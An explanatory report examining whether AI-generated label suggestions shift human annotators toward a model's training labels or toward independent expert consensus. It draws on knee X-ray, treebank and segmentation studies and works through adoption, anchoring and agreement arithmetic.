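# Do AI suggestions pull human annotators toward a model's training labels or toward independent expert consensus?

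## How labels, suggestions and reference standards are made

Data annotation means attaching labels to images, sentences, recordings or other items. Researchers use some labels to train a computer model to do the same job, and others as the answer key when they test a model or a person. In many projects a model now suggests each label, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it.

Suppose a student says a knee X-ray shows osteoarthritis, a wearing-down of the joint, then changes her answer to no after seeing that a model said no. Whether she improved depends on whose label counts as correct. The change raises her score if she is graded against the public image collection the model learned from and it lists the knee as healthy, but lowers it if she is graded against a panel of radiologists who found disease without seeing the model's answer or the collection's label. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély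 (2026) put 51 Hungarian high-school students in roughly this position in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*.

In this report, an annotator is anyone who assigns labels to data, from a specialist doctor to a crowdworker doing small paid tasks online. A suggestion, or pre-annotation, is the model's answer shown to the annotator. An unaided label is the one the annotator gives before seeing the suggestion, and an aided label is the one given after. The reference standard is the set of labels used to score the annotator's answers.

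### Training labels and what a model does with them

A model's training labels are the human labels it learns from. Annotators usually produce them under written rules. For knee osteoarthritis, the common rule is the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no sign of the disease) to 4 (severe) and is based on bony outgrowths and the narrowing of the gap between the bones. Written rules don't settle every question, such as how faint an outgrowth can be and still count, so annotators settle the rest by habit. A systematic habit of this kind is called a labelling convention.

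Expert time is expensive, so many projects take their labels from records written for another purpose. Image models for knee MRI are usually trained on labels extracted from radiologists' written reports. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) uses competition data with a training set of 4,407 knee studies, 58 of which were labelled directly by two radiologists and an adjudicator.

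During training, the model receives an image as a grid of numbers and outputs a probability for each possible label. A program compares that output with the training label, adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next image, usually going through the whole set many times. Only the labels provide information about which answers are correct. Large language models are a partial exception, since they learn mostly from general text and can propose labels from a written instruction, without drawing on any single set of training labels.

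Developers then test the model on items they held back from training. *Knee-xRAI* (2026), a system for grading knee X-rays, splits 8,260 graded films from one public collection into 5,778 for training, 826 for checks during development and 1,656 for the final test. The grades in all three parts come from the same source, so a good test result shows that the model reproduces that source's grading on new films, but not that it grades knees correctly. A reference standard is a training standard if it comes from the same people, rules or repository as the training labels.

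### How suggestions reach annotators, and why projects use them

The simplest interface shows the suggestion beside the item, and the annotator enters a label. A stronger one pre-fills the label, so an annotator who changes nothing accepts it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared text suggestions, text suggestions identified as AI-generated, and suggestions already highlighted as the chosen labels. The five annotators of an item were significantly more likely to agree unanimously when the labels were pre-filled.

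A third arrangement withholds the suggestion until the annotator has committed to an answer. The students in the knee study ticked the features they saw, gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence before the model's verdict appeared. This gives researchers an unaided and an aided label from the same person on the same item, minutes or seconds apart. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the FDA, the American drug and device regulator, on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, separates tools used for a second look after a normal reading from tools available throughout. For tools available throughout, it describes two reading sessions, one with the software and one without, and recommends at least four weeks between them so that readers forget the cases.

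Projects use suggestions mostly to save time. *AnnoABSA* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling opinions in text, gives this as the main motive for the tool's language-model suggestions. The time saved varies a good deal. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of ambiguous video clips, pre-annotations cut the average time per clip from 190 to 146 seconds, and 72% of participants worked faster with them. Projects also hope to get better labels than the model would produce alone, because a person who checks the model's labels should catch some of its errors.

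Both hopes go back at least to the Penn Treebank, a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English with grammatical labels. Its builders had to tag every word with a part of speech, such as noun or adjective, and ran an experiment to decide whether annotators should tag from scratch or correct a machine's tags (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993, *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*). Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics tagged four texts of about 2,000 words each by hand, then corrected four other texts that PARTS, a statistical tagger from AT&T Bell Labs, had already tagged.

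| | Tagging by hand | Correcting the tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per 1,000 words | 44 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Average disagreement between two annotators | 7.2% of words | 4.1% of words |
| Average error against the benchmark | 5.4% of words | 4.0% of words |

Correcting did better on every measure, and the project adopted it. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) report in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* that treebanks for German, French, Arabic and other languages followed the same practice.

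The accuracy figure is weaker evidence than the speed figure. *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English* (Marcus, Santorini and Magerman, 1990) gives a fuller account of the same experiment. Every annotator tagged by hand first and corrected second, on different texts, so the effect of the suggestions can't be separated from the effects of practice and text difficulty. The second set of texts seems to have been easier, at least for the machine, since the tagger's raw output differed from the benchmark on 7.8% of words, compared with 9.6% in the hand-tagged set. The 1993 paper presents a fall from 9.6% to 5.4% as the result of correction, but in the 1990 account both figures come from the hand-tagged texts, and the corrected texts went from 7.8% to 4.0%. Practice and easier texts are very unlikely to have halved the working time, but they could quite possibly have produced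 the gap of 1.4 percentage points in errors between hand tagging and correction.

The researchers built the benchmark from the tags of the Brown Corpus, an older collection from which they had also drawn the texts. They converted those tags to their own scheme and corrected the result by hand. The tagger, PARTS, had also been trained on Brown Corpus material, so its training labels and the benchmark shared a source. An annotator who left a Brown-style tag unchanged therefore had a good chance of matching the benchmark. The hand correction must have weakened this link, but nobody measured by how much.

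### How a reference standard comes about

Many researchers call the answer key "ground truth" or "gold standard". In *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023) prefer "reference standard" because, they argue, every annotator brings habits and subjective judgement to the work, so the result is not absolute truth.

The cheapest reference standard is one reader's opinion, which includes all of that reader's habits. A majority vote reduces their influence. For *KneeFS-Net* (2026), another model for knee X-rays, three radiologists graded each knee without seeing one another's grades. The majority grade became the reference, or the senior radiologist's grade if all three differed. Other projects settle disagreements by discussion. In the knee study, the panel members first graded alone, then met to discuss the films on which they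 disagreed about whether the knee was healthy or diseased. Discussion can bring out a detail that two readers missed, but it can also let the most confident reader decide, whereas a vote follows a rule that others can repeat.

Some labels can be checked against evidence other than a person's reading of the item. The FDA guidance lists biopsies, laboratory tests, follow-up examinations and the output of another device among the possible bases for a reference standard. A biopsy can show whether a shadow on a breast X-ray was cancer. No such test exists for whether a word is a noun or an adjective, or whether a comment is insulting. Kellgren-Lawrence grades are more like these judgments than one might expect of a medical label, because they describe how the X-ray looks.

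An independent consensus is a reference standard agreed by experts who saw neither the model's output nor the training labels. Blinding provides most of this independence, but the choice of experts also matters. Drukker and colleagues advise testing a model against annotators other than those who labelled its training data, because people tend to agree with themselves. The FDA asks that the clinicians who set the standard not be among those whose performance is being tested. *KneeFS-Net* acknowledges the same problem. Each of its three radiologists contributed to the consensus, so comparing them with it would overstate their performance.

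Independent experts can still be wrong. They may have trained in the same tradition as the people who made the training labels, or they may draw the line between healthy and diseased in a different but equally defensible place. A disputed item is one whose label differs between the training standard and the independent consensus. An indeterminate item is one that experts cannot place in either main class. For example, grade 1 on the knee scale means a doubtful case, and a project that needs yes-or-no labels has to drop such films or assign them to one of the two classes.

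### Measures of correctness and agreement

Accuracy is the share of labels that match the reference standard. It can mislead when most items belong to one class. If 90 of 100 films show no disease, an annotator who never reports disease scores 90%.

Sensitivity is the share of items labeled positive in the reference standard that the annotator also called positive. Specificity is the corresponding share for negatives, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of the annotator's positive calls that are also positive in the standard. It is twice the product of precision and sensitivity, divided by their sum.

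Suppose the standard labels 40 of 100 films as diseased and 60 as healthy. An annotator flags 30 of the diseased films and 20 of the healthy ones. Accuracy is 70%, since 30 positive and 40 negative calls match the standard. Sensitivity is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and specificity is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Precision is 30 out of 50, or 60%, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A different standard could change all of these figures, even if the annotator's calls stayed the same.

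When annotators trace a tumour or an organ, researchers usually compare the outlines using Dice overlap, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. It ranges from 0 for outlines that don't overlap to 1 for identical outlines. For example, two outlines of 100 pixels each with 80 pixels in common have a Dice overlap of 0.8.

Agreement between annotators takes more care, because two people who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

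kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators each call half the films positive. By chance alone, they would both call a quarter of the films positive and another quarter negative, so the expected agreement is 50%. If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If each annotator instead calls 90% of the films positive, chance alone gives 82% agreement, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero.

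Fleiss' kappa extends this correction to more than two annotators, as long as every item receives the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha also works when labels are missing, and on an ordered scale it can count small differences as less disagreement than large ones.

Agreement measures don't show whether annotators are right, and suggestions make the measures harder to interpret. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) point out that agreement may overstate quality when several annotators saw the same pre-annotations. In the Penn figures, disagreement fell from 7.2% without suggestions to 4.1% with them. This could mean that the tagger's output helped people notice the right answer, or that two people left the same tag unchanged. A later paper, *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, uses the 7.2% figure to argue that a widely quoted 97% agreement between human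 taggers may be too high.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Psychologists use two terms for the pull of a suggestion, anchoring and automation bias, which writers on annotation often treat as the same thing. Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement close to a value seen beforehand, which can come from a machine, a colleague or the annotator's own earlier answer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a recommendation because it came from an automated system. Beck and colleagues note that this bias grows when the system has already performed well. It leads to two kinds of error, which Baltay and colleagues call omission (overlooking a problem that the machine missed) and commission (accepting a false suggestion).

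Hiding the source of a label is one way to separate trust in machines from anchoring, the pull of an answer the annotator has already seen. Berzak and colleagues did not tell their reviewers whether a person or a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, had produced the labels. If such reviewers still drift toward the labels they are shown, trust in machines is unlikely to be the reason. Most studies of aided annotation tell annotators that the suggestion comes from a model. In those studies both effects push the same way, so nobody can say how much each contributes. The two effects also call for different remedies. A warning about the model's error rate might reduce misplaced trust, but anchoring could remain because the annotator has still seen the suggested number or outline.

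Researchers can measure movement toward a suggestion without a reference standard, by comparing unaided labels with aided ones. Measuring over-reliance requires a standard, because over-reliance means accepting a suggestion that is wrong by the chosen standard. The student who changed her answer from yes to no therefore over-relied on the model if the standard is the panel's labels, but not if it is the image collection's labels.

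## Why the same suggestions can raise one score and lower the other

Annotators see the item and the model's suggestion but never the training labels, so any pull toward those labels has to come through the suggestions. The pull's strength depends on how often annotators take the model's answer over their own, and on how much more closely the model's answers match the training labels than the annotators' unaided answers would.

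### A simple model of adoption

Suppose an annotator takes the suggestion with probability a on every item, easy or hard, and otherwise keeps the label she would have given unaided. Her aided label then matches a reference standard S with probability a × P(model = S) + (1 − a) × P(unaided = S). Subtracting her unaided score leaves the gain:

gain on S = a × [P(model = S) − P(unaided = S)]

Suggestions raise an annotator's score on a standard when the model matches that standard more often than she does unaided, and lower it when the model matches it less often. The rate at which she adopts suggestions affects only the size of the change. The same suggestions can therefore raise her score on one standard and lower it on another.

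Suppose there are 100 items with two possible labels, such as healthy and diseased. The training standard and the independent consensus give the same label on 80 of them. On those 80, the model gives that shared label 68 times and the annotator gives it 64 times. On the 20 disputed items, the model gives the training standard's label 16 times and the annotator gives it 6 times. Because there are only two labels, their remaining answers on the disputed items match the consensus. If a is 0.5, the scores are as follows.

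| Matches with each standard | Agreed items (80) | Disputed items (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training standard: model | 68 | 16 | 84 |
| Training standard: annotator unaided | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Training standard: annotator aided | 66 | 11 | 77 |
| Consensus: model | 68 | 4 | 72 |
| Consensus: annotator unaided | 64 | 14 | 78 |
| Consensus: annotator aided | 66 | 9 | 75 |

The annotator's score rises 7 points against the training labels and falls 3 points against the expert consensus. A team that had only the training labels to score against would conclude that the suggestions had helped.

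The result depends a good deal on the annotator. A beginner who gets 50 of the agreed items right and splits the disputed ones evenly scores 60 on both standards. The same suggestions, adopted at the same rate, raise her scores to 72 on the training standard and 66 on the consensus. Her consensus score rises even though she moves toward the training standard on the disputed items, so a gain on the consensus doesn't rule out conformity. An expert from the same tradition as the people who made the training labels might already give their label on 16 of the 20 disputed items. The suggestions then cause no net change on those items, so her gains on the two standards are equal.

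### The gap comes from the disputed items

On an agreed item, a changed label raises or lowers both scores together. On a disputed item with two possible labels, it adds a point to one score and takes a point from the other. If g is the net gain on agreed items and d is the net movement toward the training standard on disputed items, then:

gain on training standard = g + d

gain on consensus = g − d

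The gap between the gains is therefore 2d. In the example, g is 2 and d is 5, so the gains are +7 and −3, and the gap is 10 points, twice the net movement of 5. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds however annotators decide which suggestions to take. A researcher who knows only the two gains can calculate g as half their sum and d as half their difference.

The two scores are comparable only if they cover the same items. If a project drops the indeterminate items from one score but keeps them in the other, part of the gap comes from the difference in items. With three or more labels, an annotator can also gain a point on one score without losing one on the other, by switching from a label that matches neither standard to the training standard's label.

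A positive d doesn't prove that the annotators got worse. If the training standard is perfect and the consensus panel makes random errors on 10 of the 100 items, those ten become disputed items, and annotators who follow a good model move toward the training standard on them because it is correct. With two labels, random errors at a rate e multiply every expected gain by 1 − 2e, so at a 10% error rate a true gain of 7 points shows up as 5.6. A smaller gain on the consensus may therefore be due only to the panel's random errors. Such errors can't turn an expected gain into a loss as long as the panel is right more than half the time, so a clear fall on the consensus alongside a rise on the training standard is much stronger evidence that the two sets of labels differ systematically.

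### When annotators don't adopt evenly

People may rely on advice most when they are unsure, and disputed items are probably harder than average. If the annotator in the example accepts 30% of suggestions on agreed items and 80% on disputed ones, g falls to 1.2 and d rises to 8. Her score against the training standard rises by 9.2 points, and her score against the consensus falls by 6.8.

The adoption formula fails most seriously when annotators can tell good suggestions from bad ones. Let r be the share of correct suggestions she accepts when her own answer would have been wrong, and q the share of wrong suggestions she accepts when her own answer would have been right. With two labels:

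gain on S = r × P(model right, unaided wrong) − q × P(model wrong, unaided right)

When r and q both equal a, this reduces to the adoption formula. When r is larger than q, the annotator can end up better than she or the model would be alone. For example, the totals in the table would fit a case where, on the 80 agreed items, only the model is right on 14 and only the annotator is right on 10. If she accepts 80% of the helpful suggestions and 20% of the harmful ones, she gains 9.2 points on these items instead of 2. If she can't make the same distinction on the disputed items and still accepts half of the suggestions, d remains 5. Her scores rise to 84.2 on the training standard and 82.2 on the consensus, so a real improvement now hides conformity that is as large as before.

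The knee X-ray study allows a rough test. Baltay and colleagues report that the students changed 243 of 2,550 diagnoses after seeing the model's. If every change was toward the model, the students accepted about 22% of the suggestions that contradicted their first answers. The model matched 70% of the public collection's labels, and the students' first answers matched 60.4%. If the students had accepted suggestions at the same 22% rate whether or not they matched the labels, their agreement with the labels would have risen by 2.1 points. It rose by 4.9. On the 27 images that the radiologist panel could place clearly as healthy or diseased, the same calculation predicts a loss of 0.3 points, but the students gained 1.5.

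The annotators chose among the suggestions with some skill. By the collection's labels, the counts imply that they accepted about 27% of the suggestions that would correct a wrong first answer and 14% of those that would replace a correct one with a wrong one. By the panel's labels, the figures are about 28% and 17%. The interface displayed the model's confidence, which may have helped them choose, but the study didn't analyse this.

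The same counts give less support to the idea that people rely on a model more when they are unsure. Students changed 12% of their diagnoses on the images that the panel called indeterminate and 7% on the clear ones, but their first answers also contradicted the model more often on the indeterminate images (roughly 55% versus 33%). When a suggestion contradicted their first answer, students accepted it about 22% of the time for both kinds of image. Radiologists might well behave differently from these students.

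Even a careful annotator has trouble rejecting an error that she would have made herself. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic for two language models that judge the same claims, and it applies equally to a person and a model. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

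If the model and the annotator are each wrong on 20% of items and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 4% of items, so the annotator's own view would contradict 80% of the model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of items, and her view would contradict only about half of the model's errors. When expert consensus is the standard, an annotator who learned the same conventions as the people who made the training labels makes errors that correlate with the model's on disputed items.

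### Why annotators agree more, even when the suggestions add nothing

Two annotators who see the same suggestions will agree more often simply because they sometimes take the same answer from the same place. If each adopts with probability a, independently of the other, the probability that they agree is:

a² + 2a(1 − a) × P(unaided = model) + (1 − a)² × P(two unaided agree)

When both annotators adopt the model's suggestion, they always agree. When only one adopts it, they agree if the other's unaided label matches the suggestion. When neither adopts it, they agree as often as they would without suggestions.

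If two unaided annotators agree on 70% of items and the model also matches each of them on 70%, the model predicts either annotator's labels no better than a third colleague would. With an adoption rate a of 0.5, agreement between the annotators still rises from 0.70 to 0.775. If the two labels are equally common, Cohen's kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.55. If the model is right exactly as often as the annotators are, the adoption formula gives no gain in accuracy. At the same adoption rate, agreement would rise slightly even if the model matched each annotator on only 56% of items.

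The calculation assumes that the two people adopt suggestions independently of each other. If they adopt suggestions on the same items, perhaps because the interface marks some as high-confidence, agreement reaches 0.85.

In the Penn Treebank experiment, disagreement between annotators fell from 7.2% to 4.1% of words. An adoption rate of about 0.66 would explain the whole fall, even if the tagger agreed with each annotator no more often than the annotators agreed with one another.

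### Outlines and scores

Annotators who draw a border or give a number can go part of the way toward a suggestion, so a weighted average describes them better than a choice between two labels:

aided estimate = w × suggestion + (1 − w) × unaided estimate

Psychologists already used this equation for other kinds of judgement, and Choplin and Tawney applied it to anchoring in *Mathematically Modeling Anchoring Effects* (2010). They asked 160 passengers on Chicago's elevated trains how tall the Sears Tower was. Half first said whether it was taller or shorter than 1,367 feet. The weight on that anchor was 0.47.

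The equation requires the estimate a person would have given without the anchor. Choplin and Tawney argue that asking for a number twice can't provide this, since the first number would influence the second. They instead had their passengers mark the tower's height on a drawing, and used the group that saw no anchor to convert marks to feet. Annotation studies that collect an unaided and an aided label in quick succession have the same problem, because the annotator's first answer also acts as an anchor. These studies may therefore understate how far a suggestion would move someone who hadn't committed to an answer.

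Turner and Schley (2016), in *The anchor integration model*, set out to measure anchoring because, they write, earlier theories had made only qualitative predictions. They built one version of their model for comparing groups of people and another for differences between individuals, and fitted each to data from two experiments. The fullest description of the mechanism here comes from Wu, Farmer and colleagues (2026), in *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task*. A person holds a noisy estimate of her own and receives a second noisy signal from the anchor, and she combines the two by Bayes' rule. The less noisy source gets more weight. If both kinds of noise follow a normal distribution, the weight on the anchor is:

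w = (variance of own estimate) / (variance of own estimate + variance of anchor signal)

If an annotator's own estimate has a standard deviation of 10 and the anchor signal has a standard deviation of 20, the anchor gets a weight of 0.2. If the annotator's standard deviation doubles to 20, the anchor's weight rises to 0.5. This would be a reason to expect more conformity on hard items.

Wu and colleagues' own results don't fit that expectation well. They had 45 people estimate the height of a virtual platform after comparing it with an anchor, a number 4 metres too high or too low. A more detailed scene made the estimates more accurate but didn't weaken the anchor's effect. In a second experiment, the best-fitting weight on the anchor was 0.19.

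The weighted average also predicts that people's answers will bunch together. If everyone sees the same suggestion, the variance of their estimates is multiplied by (1 − w)². Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, found this bunching in a forecasting tournament on political and economic questions. The average variance of the forecasts fell from 0.073 to 0.052 when forecasters could see a machine's prediction. On average, they put a weight of 0.86 on their own view and 0.14 on the machine's. The weight on the suggestion was 0.14, 0.19 and 0.47 in three different tasks, so a labelling project can't rely on a value from another task and has to collect its own unaided estimates.

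Suppose an annotator is outlining a tumour. The independent consensus outline has an area of 100 square millimetres, while the training standard uses wider borders and gives 120. The model suggests 118, and the annotator's unaided outlines average 104. With w at 0.5, her average moves halfway to the suggestion, to 111. That average is 9 square millimetres from the training standard, down from 16, but 11 from the consensus, up from 4.

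A smaller weight can have a different effect, because the suggestion also makes her areas vary less. If her unaided areas have a standard deviation of 10, her typical (root-mean-square) error against the consensus is 10.8. It rises to 12.1 when w is 0.5 but falls to 10.5 when w is 0.2. At 0.2, her average is further from the consensus than when she works unaided, but her individual outlines are slightly closer to it.

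In real editing, w varies along the outline. In *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a mathematical review of how people correct outlines, Sporring (2026) distinguishes the labels a person wants (the target) from what she chooses to mark after seeing a prediction (the response). She may leave a stretch of border alone because she approved it or because she never examined it. Either way, w is effectively 1 there, while it may be close to 0 where she redraws the line.

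The weight annotators give a suggestion also depends on how far off it is. According to earlier research that Wu and colleagues cite, anchors have much less influence when they are implausibly extreme. Annotators will probably be quick to reject an outline around the wrong organ. But a border drawn 2 millimetres too far out looks reasonable, and many labelling conventions differ in roughly this way.

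### Three kinds of pull

Annotators can move toward a model's suggestions without moving toward its training labels. They may be picking up errors peculiar to one model, errors that many models share, or the convention in the training labels, and testing each possibility requires different data.

Errors specific to one model come from its design and from chance events in its training. Researchers need a second model of similar quality to detect whether suggestions pull annotators toward these errors. One group of annotators sees model A's suggestions and another sees model B's. If each group matches its own model's mistakes more often than the other model's, the pull is specific to the model. Berzak and colleagues made this comparison with two parsers.

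That comparison would miss errors that many models share, and such errors are common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Because the leaderboards' answer keys determined which answers counted as wrong, some of the shared errors could be errors in the keys.

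Switching to an unrelated model may therefore help less than hoped. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true-or-false claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and it was slightly higher with another way of reading the verdicts. To measure a pull toward shared errors, researchers need labels made without AI suggestions and the output of several models, preferably models trained on different people's labels. They can then look at items where the models agree with one another but contradict both reference standards. Following the models on those items lowers both scores equally.

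A pull toward the training labels' convention shows up only on disputed items. Measuring it requires labels from both the training source and an independent panel on the same items, along with the annotators' unaided labels. Even then, a model may give the training standard's label on a disputed item for another reason, such as a faint outgrowth being hard for any model to detect. The cleanest test would be to train two models of the same design on the same images, one with each set of labels, and randomly assign annotators to them. Any systematic difference between the two groups of annotators would then come from the labels.

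Without such a comparison, researchers should at least check whether the model reproduces the convention. The worked example assumes that the model matches the training standard on 80% of disputed items. In the knee study, the model matched the public collection's label on 17 of the 28 images (61%) where the panel disagreed with that label, and on 18 of the 22 where the panel agreed.

### Answer keys that contain the answer

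So far the reference standard has existed independently of the suggestions. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, use the term incorporation bias for cases where a test's result helps decide who counts as having the disease. This raises the test's measured sensitivity and specificity. One of their examples is a study of how well a blood protein, troponin T, predicted major cardiac events, which included heart attacks defined by raised troponin T. Catalog of Bias, a reference work on research errors, gives a similar example of prostate cancer studies in which the result of a PSA blood test was part of the final criteria for having the cancer.

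Circular reasoning is harder to notice when it comes from an expert's judgment. Kohn and colleagues describe a study in which two cardiologists decided which patients had heart failure after reading their charts, which included chest X-rays. The best clinical predictor of heart failure was an enlarged heart on the X-ray, but this mostly shows that the cardiologists had relied on that sign to make the diagnosis.

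AI studies can make the same mistake. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) object to it in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on a study of commercial software for dog and cat X-rays. The study, they write, took the median opinion of the readers as the truth and counted the software among the readers. In a simplified case, two radiologists and a model vote on each film. If the radiologists disagree on 30 films out of 100, the model's vote decides all 30, so the model is correct by definition on those films.

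A reference standard built by correcting a model's output has the same flaw in a milder form. If the people who build it adopt suggestions at rate a, the standard matches the model with probability a + (1 − a) × P(unaided = model). When a is 0.5, a model that matches their unaided labels on 70% of items will match the standard on 85%, even though the model hasn't changed. Later annotators who follow its suggestions will also score well against that standard. If the standard is used as training data, the bias toward the first model's labels can pass to the next model.

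A training standard usually doesn't suffer from incorporation bias in this strict sense, since people made the labels before the model existed. But the model and the standard share a source, which Kohn and colleagues discuss separately, as the problem of an imperfect gold standard. An imperfect standard makes a test look worse than it is if the two err independently, and usually makes it look better if they err on the same patients. In a study of whooping cough, a genetic test detected 10 of 27 true cases, a sensitivity of 37%. Bacterial culture, the traditional standard, found only eight of the 27. The genetic test was positive in five of those eight, so its apparent sensitivity against culture was 62.5%.

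Kohn and colleagues add that a biased study can still be informative if one knows which way the bias runs. In their example, a study of X-rays for detecting blocked shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain, counted a shunt as blocked if the neurosurgeon decided to operate. *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (2008) points out that the surgeons had undoubtedly used the scans in deciding. Even with this bias, the X-rays missed too many blocked shunts to be relied on, and an unbiased study could only have made them look worse. By the same reasoning, if suggestions move annotators toward the training standard on disputed items, the gain on the consensus must be smaller than the gain on the training standard, so suggestions that don't raise the training score don't raise the consensus score either.

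## How a model takes on the conventions of its training labels

To test whether a model takes on the conventions of its training labels, researchers would ideally train two networks on the same images, each with a different set of labels, then score both networks against both sets. This test doesn't require showing anyone a model's suggestions.

Shwartzman, Gazit and colleagues (2019), in *The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training*, trained networks on two raters' outlines of brain lesions, using 21 MRI scans of people with multiple sclerosis. The first rater had four years of experience at the task and the second had ten. On new scans, the network trained on the first rater's outlines had a Dice overlap of 0.82 with that rater and 0.74 with the second. The network trained on the second rater's outlines scored 0.82 against the second and 0.72 against the first.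 The two raters' own outlines overlapped by 0.73, so each network agreed with the other rater about as much as its own rater did. The networks had the same design and training procedure, so the difference probably came from the labels. A network trained on both raters' outlines scored 0.80 and 0.79 against them.

The networks were also more consistent than the raters. The first rater marked a smaller total lesion volume than the second on 15 of the 21 scans, while the first rater's network marked a smaller volume than the second rater's network on 20. This is probably because a rater's random slips cannot be predicted from the image and largely cancel out in training, while the network learns habits that recur from scan to scan.

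The same study compared two sets of outlines of brain haemorrhages on 28 CT scans. A radiologist had drawn one set by hand and made the other by correcting a program's proposals. Again, each network better matched the kind of outlines it was trained on (0.86 against 0.79, and 0.87 against 0.80). The program's proposals may have caused some of the difference between the two sets, in which case the network trained on the corrected outlines learned the effect of those proposals too.

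### Comparing networks against the same annotator

*Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version of this test. Four radiologists outlined tumours of the upper throat on MRI scans of 120 patients, and the researchers kept 20 of those patients for the final test. The table gives the Dice overlap, in percent, between each of four networks' outlines and each radiologist's.

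| Network trained on | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | Radiologist 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 85.9 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 75.8 |
| Radiologist 2 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Radiologist 3 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 74.5 |
| Radiologist 4 | 78.8 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 74.3 |

The columns give the fairer comparison, because each one tests different networks against the same person. For radiologists 1, 2 and 3, the network trained on their own outlines matches them better than the other networks do, by 6.4, 1.2 and 3.3 points respectively. With 20 test patients, the smallest of these margins could easily be chance. The rows are harder to interpret. The networks trained on radiologists 2 and 4 both match radiologist 1 better than the person they learned from, but every network does fairly well against radiologist 1, whose outlines may simply be easier to predict.

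Radiologist 4 is the exception, which might be due to inconsistency, since a network can learn an annotator's habit only if the annotator keeps to it. The researchers also took lung nodules that four people had outlined, sorted each nodule's outlines by area, and assigned them to four artificial annotators, so that each was perfectly consistent in how large or small it drew. For all four, the annotator's own network was the closest match.

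Some developers now build models to reproduce these habits on request. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) lists about ten such systems, which typically take the annotator's identity as an extra input. Liu and colleagues' own model, which is of this type, matched all four radiologists better than the separately trained networks did, by 3.4 points on average. Schulz and colleagues found that models personalised to single annotators can learn individual habits from text as well.

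### One annotator's habits in the results

Earlier work with less complete designs had suggested the same. In *Deep learning-enabled multi-organ segmentation in whole-body mouse scans*, Schoppe, Pan and colleagues (2020) trained a network called AIMOS to outline the organs of mice on CT scans. All its training outlines followed one annotator, and a second expert independently outlined some of the scans. AIMOS's outlines consistently overlapped more with the first annotator's than with the second's, and more than the two annotators' outlines overlapped with each other. The researchers concluded that AIMOS exceeded human performance when judged against one expert but only equalled it when judged against the other.

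The gap was wider on ordinary scans, where the spleen is hard to see, than on scans with a contrast agent that makes it visible. On ordinary scans, AIMOS's spleen outlines had a median Dice overlap of 73% with the first annotator's, while the two annotators' outlines overlapped by 37%. On contrast scans, the figures were 89% and 82%. This suggests that learned conventions matter most on the items where annotators would find a suggestion most useful.

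AIMOS didn't copy everything in its training labels. In one scan the human annotator had marked the bladder in the wrong place, and the network's outline didn't overlap with that label at all. Isolated mistakes, like random slips, are hard for a network to learn. The study's main weakness is that nobody trained a second network on the second annotator's labels, so some of the network's closer match to the first annotator could reflect how predictable that annotator was.

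A labelling habit that a model learns from its training data can change a scientific result. In *On the objectivity, reliability, and validity of deep learning enabled bioimage analyses*, Segebarth, Griebel and colleagues (2020) asked five experts to mark cell nuclei that glowed with a protein linked to brain activity in 36 training images and nine test images of mouse brains. The researchers trained four networks on each expert's labels and others on consensus labels. They calculated the consensus using STAPLE, a statistical method that gives more weight to annotators who agree with the rest. They also combined consensus networks into ensembles of four.

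The networks then measured the protein in mice that had returned to a place they had explored before, some of which had received electric shocks there, and in mice that had stayed in their home cages. In one part of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, every consensus network and ensemble detected significantly brighter marked nuclei in the returning mice. All four networks trained on expert 1 detected no significant increase in brightness. They did detect an increase in the number of marked nuclei, as the others did, so expert 1's habits affected the conclusion about brightness but not the one about number.

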